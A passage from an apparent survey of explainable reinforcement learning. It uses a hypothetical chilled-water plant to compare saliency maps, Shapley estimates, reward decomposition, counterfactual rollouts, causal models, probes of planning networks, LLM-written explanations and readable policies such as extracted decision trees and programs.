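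In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers fixed the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. The policy earned less reward under all four changes, usually because the player died early, yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map correctly marked the score as an influence on the policy, which is useful to know and rather worrying, but it did not show how the score affected the policy's actions.

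The third explanation was that the policy responds to nearby enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter on the saliency map. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring a policy but not for explaining it. Their tests used images, in which a viewer has to guess what a bright patch represents. A plant's sensors are named, so it is easier to tell what the salient inputs represent, but inferring the policy's reasons from them is just as risky. For example, if the load and the electricity price are salient before an early start, an engineer may conclude that the policy is cooling the building ahead of the expensive hours. The engineer could test this in a simulator by moving the price rise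 two hours later and checking whether the early start moves too.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) uses automatic tests to compare five methods that create saliency maps by covering or altering parts of the image, on four Atari games. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. Another starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the pixels in order of the importance the map assigns them. If the map is good, the network's original output should return quickly.

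Huber and colleagues found that the maps from one method, Noise Sensitivity, changed only slightly when they randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into values for the actions. Atrey and colleagues had also used this method, so some of their findings may reflect its weakness. Huber and colleagues also found that performance differed considerably depending on whether they tested a map against the value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action, so an engineer can't pick one method as the best for every purpose.

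Different explanations can pass such tests. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to policies that plan delivery routes. Altering the top-ranked location changed the decision in about half the steps. The three methods scored almost equally on this test but highlighted different kinds of input. The tests can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

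### Better estimates

Shapley values also require a lot of computation. A plant with fifty readings has 2⁵⁰ subsets of inputs, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and each needs its own estimate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains two extra networks to avoid this. The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some inputs blanked out. Since many states look the same once inputs are missing, it learns the average probabilities across those states, which is v(C). The second network learns to predict the Shapley values for any state directly.

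They checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. They then trained it on versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, and the number of training updates hardly grew. This suggests that training remains practical at that size, but they couldn't check the method's accuracy there because nobody can calculate the exact values.

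The method can also explain a policy that is still learning, but when the policy improved quickly, the explanations stayed accurate only if the extra networks received about ten updates for every policy update. For a plant that retrains its controller, updating these networks takes less computation than training them from scratch each time. But plant readings vary continuously, and Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that logs contain only sparse information about which continuous states occur. They have not yet tested the method on a real system or with users.

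An extra network can also misrepresent the policy. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding random inputs while training the policy itself, so the network learns what to infer when a reading is missing. In a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper, its scores for expected return had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the exact values, compared with 0.66 for a separate network. In noughts and crosses its correlation was only 0.67, so even in a game with nine squares the estimated ranking was often partly wrong. The method also shows which inputs reduce the uncertainty about the return. It has to be part of training, so it can't explain a policy already installed in a plant.

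None of these scores measures how a missing reading affects the later steps of a task. Kim and Park (2026) measured this in *IMPACT-VLA* for a simulated robot arm with cameras, joint sensors and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases, replaced one or more inputs during chosen phases, and reran the whole task to see whether it still succeeded. The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. This was a more faithful way to identify the inputs that the task depended on than measuring the immediate change in the action. It required 128 random orderings of the inputs and phases for each task, with a new run at every step of each ordering. All the runs for a task began from the same state, which a working cooling plant can't reproduce.

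## Can an action be explained by what it is expected to achieve?

To learn what the plant gains from starting a second chiller early, an operator has to compare what would happen if it started now with what would happen if it didn't. Even an accurate ranking of the inputs behind the decision leaves this out. An explanation of why a policy took one action instead of a specific alternative is called a contrastive explanation. The comparison can come from the policy's own value estimates, a simulation, or a causal model of the plant.

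### Splitting the value into parts

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed a form of reward decomposition that trains one Q-value for each type of reward and ranks the actions by the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For the invented plant, the parts are energy, wear and overheating. To keep the example simple, suppose the choice made now holds for the whole afternoon, so staying on one chiller means the second won't start before evening.

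| Part | Start the second chiller | Stay on one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Wear | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Overheating | 0 | −25 | +25 |
| Total | −45 | −55 | +10 |

Starting the second chiller adds 15 to the cost, 10 for electricity and 5 for wear, to avoid an overheating penalty of 25. The operator can now dispute a particular figure. If a tenant has just cancelled a conference and the penalty would be only 12, staying on one chiller costs 42, which is 3 less than starting the second.

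Three parts are easy to understand, but some rewards have more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages add up to 15, so the advantage of 25 for overheating is enough. If that 25 were split into 14 for the offices and 11 for a server room, the explanation would need both.

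Each update to a Q-value depends on an assumed next action, and the parts are correct only if they all use the same one. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each part using the action that is best for that part alone. At the plant, the energy estimate would be based on the second chiller staying off, while the overheating estimate would be based on it starting at the next opportunity. The chiller can't do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the best total.

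In a small grid world, the HRA policy stopped beside a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its estimate for gold included bars it could still collect elsewhere, and taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The corrected method found the best route, and its estimates for each part had almost no error. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to the right values when the algorithm stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

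The parts can also expose problems with the reward or the learning method that are not visible in the total. On a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their policies depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide training. Near the landing pad, the penalty for crashing hardly affected the choice of action. They also noticed large positive values for parts that could only be penalties, and traced the error to the optimisation method.

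Reward parts explain a choice most directly when the policy takes the action with the highest total, but in an actor-critic method a separate policy network chooses the action. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to many actor-critic algorithms to help diagnose problems during design. An engineer using it this way should also check that the policy network favours the action with the highest estimated value.

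If the policy can choose another action in five minutes, comparing the Q-values or their parts means comparing starting the second chiller now with starting it slightly later, so most of the wear appears in both columns. The operator probably wants to compare running two chillers all afternoon with running only one.

### Simulating both futures

An engineer can make that longer comparison in a simulator by setting two copies of the simulated plant to the current state. The engineer starts the second chiller in one copy and keeps it off until evening in the other, and the policy makes all the remaining decisions in both. The water might pass 9 °C at 14:40 with one chiller but never exceed 7.5 °C with two. Each simulated run is called a rollout, and a run with an action that the policy did not choose is a counterfactual rollout.

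Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use rollouts to explain a policy that controls two pumps in a simulated system of four connected water tanks. Its task is to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Users can hold an alternative action for an interval instead of changing a single step. In one example, holding the pumps at fixed voltages for 200 seconds made one lower tank overshoot its target and left the other below its own. The program also splits the expected return by part and by time:

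Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

where rₜ,ₖ is the reward for part k at step t. The user can see when each cost arises as well as how large it is.

A rollout is only as accurate as its model, and an error near a threshold can reverse the answer. Suppose one chiller can remove 800 kW of heat and the simulator predicts a load of 850 kW. If the prediction is 10% too high, the true load is about 773 kW, and one chiller would have been enough. The heating network at the ETA Research Factory shows the risk of relying on a simulator, since its policy kept the water much closer to the target temperature in simulation than on the real equipment.

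Even a perfect simulator shows only what follows from an action. Suppose one policy starts a second chiller because it is noon, and another does so because the load is rising. On a day when the load rises at noon, the simulator predicts the same outcome for both. That outcome may justify starting the chiller, but it doesn't explain why either policy started it.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, tried to recover the expected future that training had used to estimate a Q-value. In their small example, the Q-value alone can't identify that future because two routes both end in a reward of 2. A simulator can show which route the finished policy takes, but not which expected states produced its value estimates during training.

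Their solution is to record those states while the policy is learning. Alongside the Q-values, the algorithm keeps a "belief map", H, which holds the expected number of future visits to each state and action, with later visits discounted. After each step it updates the map in the same way as the Q-value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, s′. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected number of visits to each state and action by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. With neural networks, the match is only approximate.

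Yau and colleagues deliberately trained one blackjack policy badly, using a small, fixed set of recorded play. Compared with a simulation of what would happen after taking another card, its belief map gave too much weight to going over 21, which explained why the policy stopped drawing too early. At a plant, a similar mismatch would be a useful warning that the value estimates rest on a future the simulator doesn't produce. However, engineers can't add a belief map to a policy that is already installed. With fifty continuous readings, they would also have to group the states coarsely.

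An operator might instead ask what would have to be different for the policy to stay on one chiller. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answer this kind of question with two learned models. A forward model predicts the result of the action the user wanted. A reverse model, trained on the same records run backwards, then reconstructs a situation that could have led to that result. The user compares this reconstruction with the actual situation.

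Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that failed to make coffee after they moved, removed or blocked an object. The reconstructed pictures helped people find the cause. They had deliberately overfitted the robot's policy to unchanging surroundings, so the test provides little evidence about policies trained in varied conditions. At the plant, the answer might be that the policy would have stayed on one chiller if the load had been 640 kW. An engineer can check this without a simulator by giving the network that state and seeing which action it chooses.

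### Following causes through a model

The EXPLAIN Project found that plant operators think in terms of causes, but a rollout is only a set of curves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) links actions to rewards through a causal graph. For the cooling plant, an arrow labelled "start chiller 2" would lead to cooling capacity, then to water temperature, then to the overheating penalty. Other arrows for the same action would lead to electricity use and wear.

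A person draws the graph. During training, the program fits an equation to each link to estimate how much a variable changes when the policy takes a given action. To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the beginning and end of the chain. To answer a "why not" question, it also follows the chain for the alternative action and reports where the two chains differ.

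In the strategy game StarCraft II, a user might ask why the policy built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The explanation compares the one depot the policy has with the three that the causal model estimates to be best, and links the depots to the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the causal model could predict the policy's next action. With linear equations, it was right 95% of the time in StarCraft, 84% on a cart-pole, and 68–70% in three other tasks. It was right only 57% of the time on a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle properly. The predictions assume that the policy takes the action with the largest effect on any variable. Good accuracy is therefore some evidence that the causal model resembles the policy, but a policy could choose the same actions for other reasons.

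The graph also has to be right. If the second chiller needs its own pump and the engineer leaves the pump out, the explanation will omit part of the electricity cost, however much data is used to fit the equations. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of a cause much more easily than a full model of the environment, and can test their assumptions against data. That seems reasonable for chillers, because engineers know the physics well. Getting the graph right is harder in a plant with many interacting loops.

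*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the causal structure from data instead of relying on a hand-drawn graph, and it can handle infinitely many actions. Someone must still divide the environment into meaningful variables. A plant's named sensors supply some of these, but hidden wear would still be missing. Logs may also contain too little variation to identify the causes.

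Engineers have little evidence for choosing between these methods. By Saulières's count, only 55 of 238 papers on explainable RL compare their method's explanations with another method's.

### Looking for a plan inside the network

If a network computed its own forecast, engineers could compare these explanations with that forecast. The best evidence that a network can compute one comes from Bush and colleagues, who used probes to find planned routes in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A probe can find information that has no influence on the network's actions, so the researchers also altered the plans to see whether the actions changed.

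The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the internal pattern for "the player will never step here" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading into the long route at its start. The player then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90.1–98.8% of trials, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with about 28–34% when they added random patterns of similar strength. Changing the planned route of a box instead succeeded in 56.2–80.6% of trials, compared with 4–32% with random patterns.

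The plans also improved when the network had more time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation. The routes decoded by the probes then predicted the player's later moves more accurately. This is hard to explain if the network only reacts to the current board.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined a similar Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found they could read its plans without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each the same shape as the board. In 59 of them, high activity on a square generally marks the direction in which the player or a box will later move from it. Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

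Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next move. They succeeded 88.1% of the time by editing the grids for the movements of boxes and the player. When they used probes instead, they succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes but only 20.7% for the player. They conclude that probes give some weight to activity that merely correlates with the plan. The low figure for the player appears to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, but Bush and colleagues redirected entire routes in specially built puzzles, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed single moves in ordinary puzzles. Some of those moves pushed a box, and the player's own planned route matters less during such moves.

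Their analysis also shows how a sensible explanation can be wrong about the mechanism. The network extends possible routes a few squares at a time, from the boxes and from the targets, and usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, which suggests that the network compares the total penalty for each route, but the 59 grids don't represent a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used the way routes connect to make the network take the longer of two routes. Someone who assumed that it compared penalties would have predicted the wrong move.

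A plant controller works under very different conditions from the Sokoban network. The Sokoban network has a memory laid out like the board and receives the whole puzzle as input, and every move has a certain result, whereas plant readings are noisy and incomplete. Engineers could still train a probe to predict from the controller's internal activity whether the second chiller will be running in an hour. But the load and the time of day already predict this fairly well, so they would need to show that the probe does better than one given only the readings. They would then need to alter the internal pattern in a simulator and check that the policy's later actions change.

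They might also find no plan, since a policy that follows a simple load threshold can work well without one. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they did not establish whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

### Putting the answer into words

Operators are unlikely to work with belief maps or probes themselves, but a language model can turn their questions into calculations and describe the results. TalkToAgent, the program that Kim and colleagues tested on the four water tanks, is designed to do this with five copies of a language model. A coordinator picks a tool, such as feature attribution or a rollout. A coder writes any new program the tool needs, an evaluator checks it, and a debugger suggests corrections. An explainer then describes the resulting charts.

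Users can ask for changes that would be awkward to specify in numbers. If someone asks what a more conservative controller would do, the program smooths the policy's commands:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the policy's command and a′ₜ is the smoothed one. With α = 0.3, each pump moves only 30% of the way towards the new command at each step. A user can also ask about an entirely different policy, such as one that switches each pump between a high and a low setting. The coder writes it, and the simulator runs it in place of the original for the chosen interval.

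Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, ten times each. With GPT-4.1, it chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when given a few worked examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried got 85.0% without examples. Many of the errors were harmless because they involved requests, such as "keep the same action", that more than one tool could handle.

Writing new policies was less reliable. The researchers made ten requests, repeated them in seven trials, and allowed up to ten attempts at each. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same mistake until its attempts ran out. The debugger greatly reduced these failures. Some programs ran without error but did the wrong thing. In one case, the user had asked for a pump to stay at its maximum whenever a tank's level was below 0.2, and the program didn't do this. The evaluator caught the error, but it is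 a language model, so the counts of such errors leave out any that it missed.

Those figures measure whether the program ran the right calculation, not whether its description was correct. For the descriptions, Kim and colleagues only discuss examples. In one, a user asked what the policy was trying to achieve "in the long run", and the explainer replied that it "sacrifices some control effort in the short term" to correct one tank sooner. The rollout showed that order of events, but not that the network had computed a trade-off between them. The answer also left out that the policy was trained with a discount factor of 0.9 and acts every 20 seconds, so its horizon is only about 200 seconds.

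Fluent wording can also hide a fault in the calculation. Kim and colleagues corrected an error in their attribution code. The correction slightly changed some of the scores and the explanations built on them, but didn't affect the main conclusions. The earlier explanations were just as fluent, so a reader could not have spotted the error from the text.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, limit the information they give the language model. They first train a decision tree to imitate the policy. To explain an action, they extract the tests the tree applied to reach it and ask the language model to explain the action from those tests. The method needs only a record of states and actions, not access to the policy's network.

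The researchers tested it on simulated rescue teams whose members followed hand-written rules, so they knew the true reason for every action. Some actions were ambiguous. A robot moving east, for example, could be exploring or going to clear rubble. When the robot was exploring, explanations based on the tree identified its strategy in 90% of cases. Explanations based on examples of its past actions, or on no record of its behaviour, never did, because the language model defaulted to the behaviour expected of a rescue robot, which is to go straight to the rubble. This is a serious risk at a plant, where a language model could easily give a textbook reason for starting a chiller even if the policy was responding to something else.

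In the same ambiguous cases, however, the tree-based explanations named the robot's exact goal only 35% of the time. Each figure comes from just 20 situations. The method reduced invented statements but didn't eliminate them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation isn't guaranteed to match the policy's actual decision process.

Readers can't be expected to catch the remaining errors. In a test with 29 people, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between whether an explanation contained invented statements and whether participants marked it as false. The estimate is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 0.26 to 10), so it doesn't prove that people can't detect such statements, but it gives a plant owner no reason to rely on operators to do so.

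A tree that closely matches the policy doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. Suppose the tree matches the policy in 95% of states and the text describes the tree correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in only about 86% of cases. Predicting the next action from the text is a useful test, but it can miss false statements. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the rate of invented statements did not correlate significantly with how well a language model predicted the next action from the explanations.

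The text therefore needs its own check, one statement at a time. An example is the sentence "The second chiller started because the load passed 720 kW, and this will keep the water below 9 °C." An engineer can check the load against the log, give the network the same state with a load of 650 kW to see whether it still starts the chiller, and run the simulator to test the claim about temperature. A program could run all three checks before the operator sees the message and leave out any statement that fails.

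## Can a policy be written in a form that an engineer can read and check?

Engineers who can read a policy directly don't need to check how closely a tree imitates it or how accurately a sentence describes the tree. They can extract a readable policy from a trained network or train one in a readable form from the start.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model can't be perfectly faithful, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which. When something goes wrong, engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

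An explanation may match a model's outputs but rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced similar scores without using race.

Rudin argues that accuracy and readability don't necessarily conflict, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, named features, though many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained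 far more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application might need an opaque model, but had not come across one.

A plant's sensor readings are also named and meaningful, which favours Rudin's view. However, these examples all involve prediction, and a controller's errors can compound. Only experiments on control can show how much performance a readable controller gives up, and their results vary widely from task to task.

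### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, an algorithm that turns a policy network into a decision tree. A simpler method would be to record the network at work and fit a tree to the record. But that record would lack the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to. VIPER adds them by repeating four steps:

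1. Run the current tree on the task and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so run the network.
2. Find the action that the network would take in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from all the data, picking important states more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. The first two steps come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. The third is new, and it depends on state importance, which is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in a state:

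I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The chiller example's Q-values of −45 and −55 give an importance of 10. In a state where the choice hardly matters, the gap might be only 0.5, so VIPER would pick the first state twenty times as often as the second. If the network outputs only probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give an importance of about 2.2. This smaller scale doesn't affect the sampling, which depends only on the relative sizes of the importance values.

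| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. On Atari Pong, the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of the image. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. Bastani and colleagues attribute VIPER's smaller tree to state importance, since VIPER doesn't use nodes to copy choices that have little effect.

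Rudin's objection to explanations doesn't apply to a tree that replaces the network, because what matters then is how well the tree runs the plant.

### Why average agreement misleads

If the network stays in control, a high average fidelity can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a tree for the hypothetical plant agrees with the network in 950 of 1,000 logged states. Twenty of the 1,000 states come just before a shutdown, and the tree agrees in only ten of them. Its fidelity is 95% overall but 50% in the states that an investigator would ask about.

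Weighting the states by importance reveals the problem. If an ordinary state has an importance of 1 and a state before a shutdown has an importance of 100, the total weight is 980 + 2,000 = 2,980. The states on which the tree agrees have a weight of 940 + 1,000 = 1,940, or 65% of the total.

Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy of a policy can match the original's actions almost everywhere and still earn no reward. Their example works like a corridor with a side door near the left end. In a version with 300 steps, going through the door earns a reward of 300, and reaching the far right end earns between 299 and 300. The original policy walks left and turns at the door. A copy that always walks left differs from the original only at the door, but it earns nothing because it never goes through. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the original almost everywhere and earns more than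 299.

State importance has two weaknesses. It comes from the network's value estimates, so if the network has never learned that a state is dangerous, VIPER will treat the state as unimportant. It also compares the best action with the worst. If a plant has ten possible actions and one would be disastrous in a given state, that state counts as important even when the tree would only confuse two harmless actions.

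### Searching for a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extract a short program instead of a tree. An engineer first writes a sketch, a language that limits what the program may contain. For a simulated racing car, their sketch allowed PID controllers and if-then conditions for switching between them. A search then had to find the conditions and all the numbers in the program.

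The search starts from a trained network. It lists program structures, shortest first, and tunes their numbers so that their outputs come close to the network's. It then runs the best program on the track, computes the network's action in each situation the program meets, and looks for a better program among similar ones. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. When the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program adjusts the engine speed towards 0.44 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise towards 0.40. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, so an engineer can see that a fault in the other 27 can't affect acceleration. The program was also less affected than the network by faults in the two sensors it uses. When the researchers blocked these half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared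 with 21 metres for the network.

The program was slower than the network by 13% on the easier training track and 45% on the harder one. Without the engineer's knowledge, supplied in the sketch, the search found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish a race. Verma and colleagues consider readability hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they offer the programs themselves as evidence of it.

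Their most striking result was that the programs could drive on new tracks, while the networks crashed on all of them. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The researchers retrained the networks with half the reward for speed.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
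|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48, 76% finished |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54, 69% finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13, all finished |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46, all finished |

Times are in minutes and seconds per lap. The percentages cover only the cautious networks that had learned their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Training was unreliable, but the networks that succeeded usually worked on new tracks too. In four of five grid-world tasks, simple networks given only the programs' inputs and their own last action also handled far larger grids than they had trained on. The programs' advantage in these tests came largely from cautious driving and a small number of inputs. Engineers can give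 a network both, so better performance in new conditions is a weak reason to choose a program, and being able to read and check it is a stronger one.

### Tables, equations and rules

Regulation gives the car industry a reason to want readable policies. The safety standard for car software, ISO 26262, makes no provision for machine learning, and engineers still rely on look-up tables. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (2025), Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues therefore trained networks to choose gears in a simulated car and converted them into tables. The networks' inputs were the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. The researchers tried 100 values of each, or a million combinations, and fitted decision trees to the networks' choices.

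Every test in a tree compares one input with a threshold, and the thresholds divide the table into rows and columns. The number of entries is

S = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) … (N_M + 1)

where Nᵢ is the number of thresholds for input i. One tree with three levels had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

In the driving test used for training, this table achieved 40.88 miles per gallon, compared with 46.50 for its network and 38.76 for a conventional gear-shifting table already tuned for fuel economy. It kept only about 27% of the network's improvement over the conventional table, but it had no faults in following the required speed, while the other two had eight each. Trees consistently matched their networks' fuel economy only when they had about nine or more levels, and a nine-level tree can have up to 512 final branches.

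Reading the table exposed a mistake. At high car and engine speeds with the pedal no more than halfway down, it specified fifth gear, although the neighbouring entries specified eighth. An engineer can change that entry and rerun the test, which would be very hard to do with a network's weights. The table also changed gear much more often than the conventional one, because the reward didn't include comfort or wear. A readable policy can make a fault in the reward easier to notice, though it doesn't correct the fault.

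This approach works because a car's gearbox needs only three inputs. With fifty readings and one threshold for each, the table would have 2⁵⁰ entries, even if the corresponding tree were fairly small. Engineers also couldn't try every combination of fifty readings, so they would have to collect states by running the policy, as VIPER does.

An equation can be more compact. For the chilled-water temperature in the invented plant, it might be

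T = 9 − 0.004 L

where L is the load in kilowatts. The target is 7 °C at 500 kW and 6 °C at 750 kW, and each extra 100 kW lowers it by 0.4 °C. Laflamme and colleagues mention earlier work that used genetic programming to extract a control policy from a network. This technique combines and alters formulas repeatedly and keeps the ones that work best.

Logical rules are useful when the conditions that affect a policy's actions have names. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* describes a method for learning such rules from recordings of a policy at work. A person supplies a vocabulary of conditions, such as "high load" or "price about to rise". The method then looks for rules that fit each action, for example "start the second chiller if the load is high and the price is about to rise". The rules can't express a condition that is missing from the vocabulary,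 even if the policy depends on it.

The same work proposes four measures for the rules. The activation rate measures how well the rules for each action match what the policy does, so the rules for starting a chiller may be reliable even if those for stopping it are not. Feature coverage measures how much each named condition matters. The other two measure how much two sets of rules differ, one in how they are written and the other in what they mean. Engineers could use these to compare a controller before and after retraining. None of the four depends on a user's opinion, so they can't show whether an operator understands the rules.

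### Training a readable policy directly

Extraction avoids the difficulty of training a tree or a table directly. A network improves through tiny changes to its weights, but changing one test near the top of a tree can alter the policy in thousands of states at once. When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree directly on the cart-pole, it scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn their gear table directly, but gave up because every entry had to be learned separately, someone had to choose the divisions in advance, and the table couldn't handle situations missing from training.

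A policy can be easier to read and check if it chooses among options, which are named multi-step skills. Each option has a condition for starting, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. At the cooling plant, "pre-cool the building" might be available before noon, lower the water temperature while it runs, and stop at two o'clock or when the building reaches 20 °C. The operator then sees one decision with a stated end instead of dozens of small commands. But the policy inside the option may still be an opaque network, and a name such as "pre-cool" can be misleading if training has changed what the skill does.

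A state machine is a similar arrangement in which an engineer can read every action and every condition for switching between actions. To leave a tight parking space, for example, a simulated car drives forward to the left until it is close to the car in front, reverses to the right, and repeats this until it can get out. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this kind of policy, which earlier researchers had developed, on parking spaces like those used in training and on tighter ones. The state machines succeeded in 26% of the familiar spaces and 16% of the tighter ones, while the neural networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. Neither approach was reliable, although two of the 30 state machines got out of all 100 tighter test spaces, which none of the 15 networks did.

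Brandner and Lucia keep the steps of a chemical plant's operation recipe and use reinforcement learning only to choose the numbers, which engineers usually tune by hand. They test this on a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the PID controllers should react, and when to start the next phase. The policy sets each number when the recipe reaches it, based on the current state of the reactor. The recipe then runs a whole phase before the policy chooses again.

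Brandner and Lucia compared four approaches on 50 simulated batches. Model predictive control was the fastest, but it used an exact model of the reactor, which a real plant wouldn't have. The recipes with learned numbers took over an hour less on average than a recipe with fixed, manually tuned numbers, and they broke no limits. The researchers also trained 288 ordinary RL policies, which controlled the reactor's inputs directly. Only 58 of these finished every batch, and the one they selected as the best was slower than the fixed recipe and broke limits in 1.54% of the states it visited.

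Here the readable structure helped the policy learn, which is the opposite of the usual trade-off. The policy had only a few decisions to make, and the recipe already contained much of what engineers know about running the reactor. An operator can read what will happen in each phase and when that phase will end. However, a neural network still chooses the 14 numbers, so the operator can't tell from the recipe why this batch should run two degrees hotter than the last. Engineers can restrict each number to a range they know to be safe, but the method has not yet run a real reactor.

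### What a proof covers

A small policy is also easier to verify mathematically. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues described the ball's motion, the tree's choices and the possible starting positions as a set of equations and inequalities. They then used a solver, which searches for values that satisfy all of them, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and doesn't return there. If there is no such ball, every ball keeps returning there, so the tree never loses.

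The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had scored perfectly in its test games, so testing had not revealed this fault. The original network handled that ball correctly, though it might have had other faults that nobody could find. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one check at the top that selects a safer action in that region. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

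This proof is about a game with no friction and perfect bounces. The researchers couldn't prove the same thing for the real Atari game because they had no model of how it moves the ball. For the cart-pole, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a simplified model of its motion.

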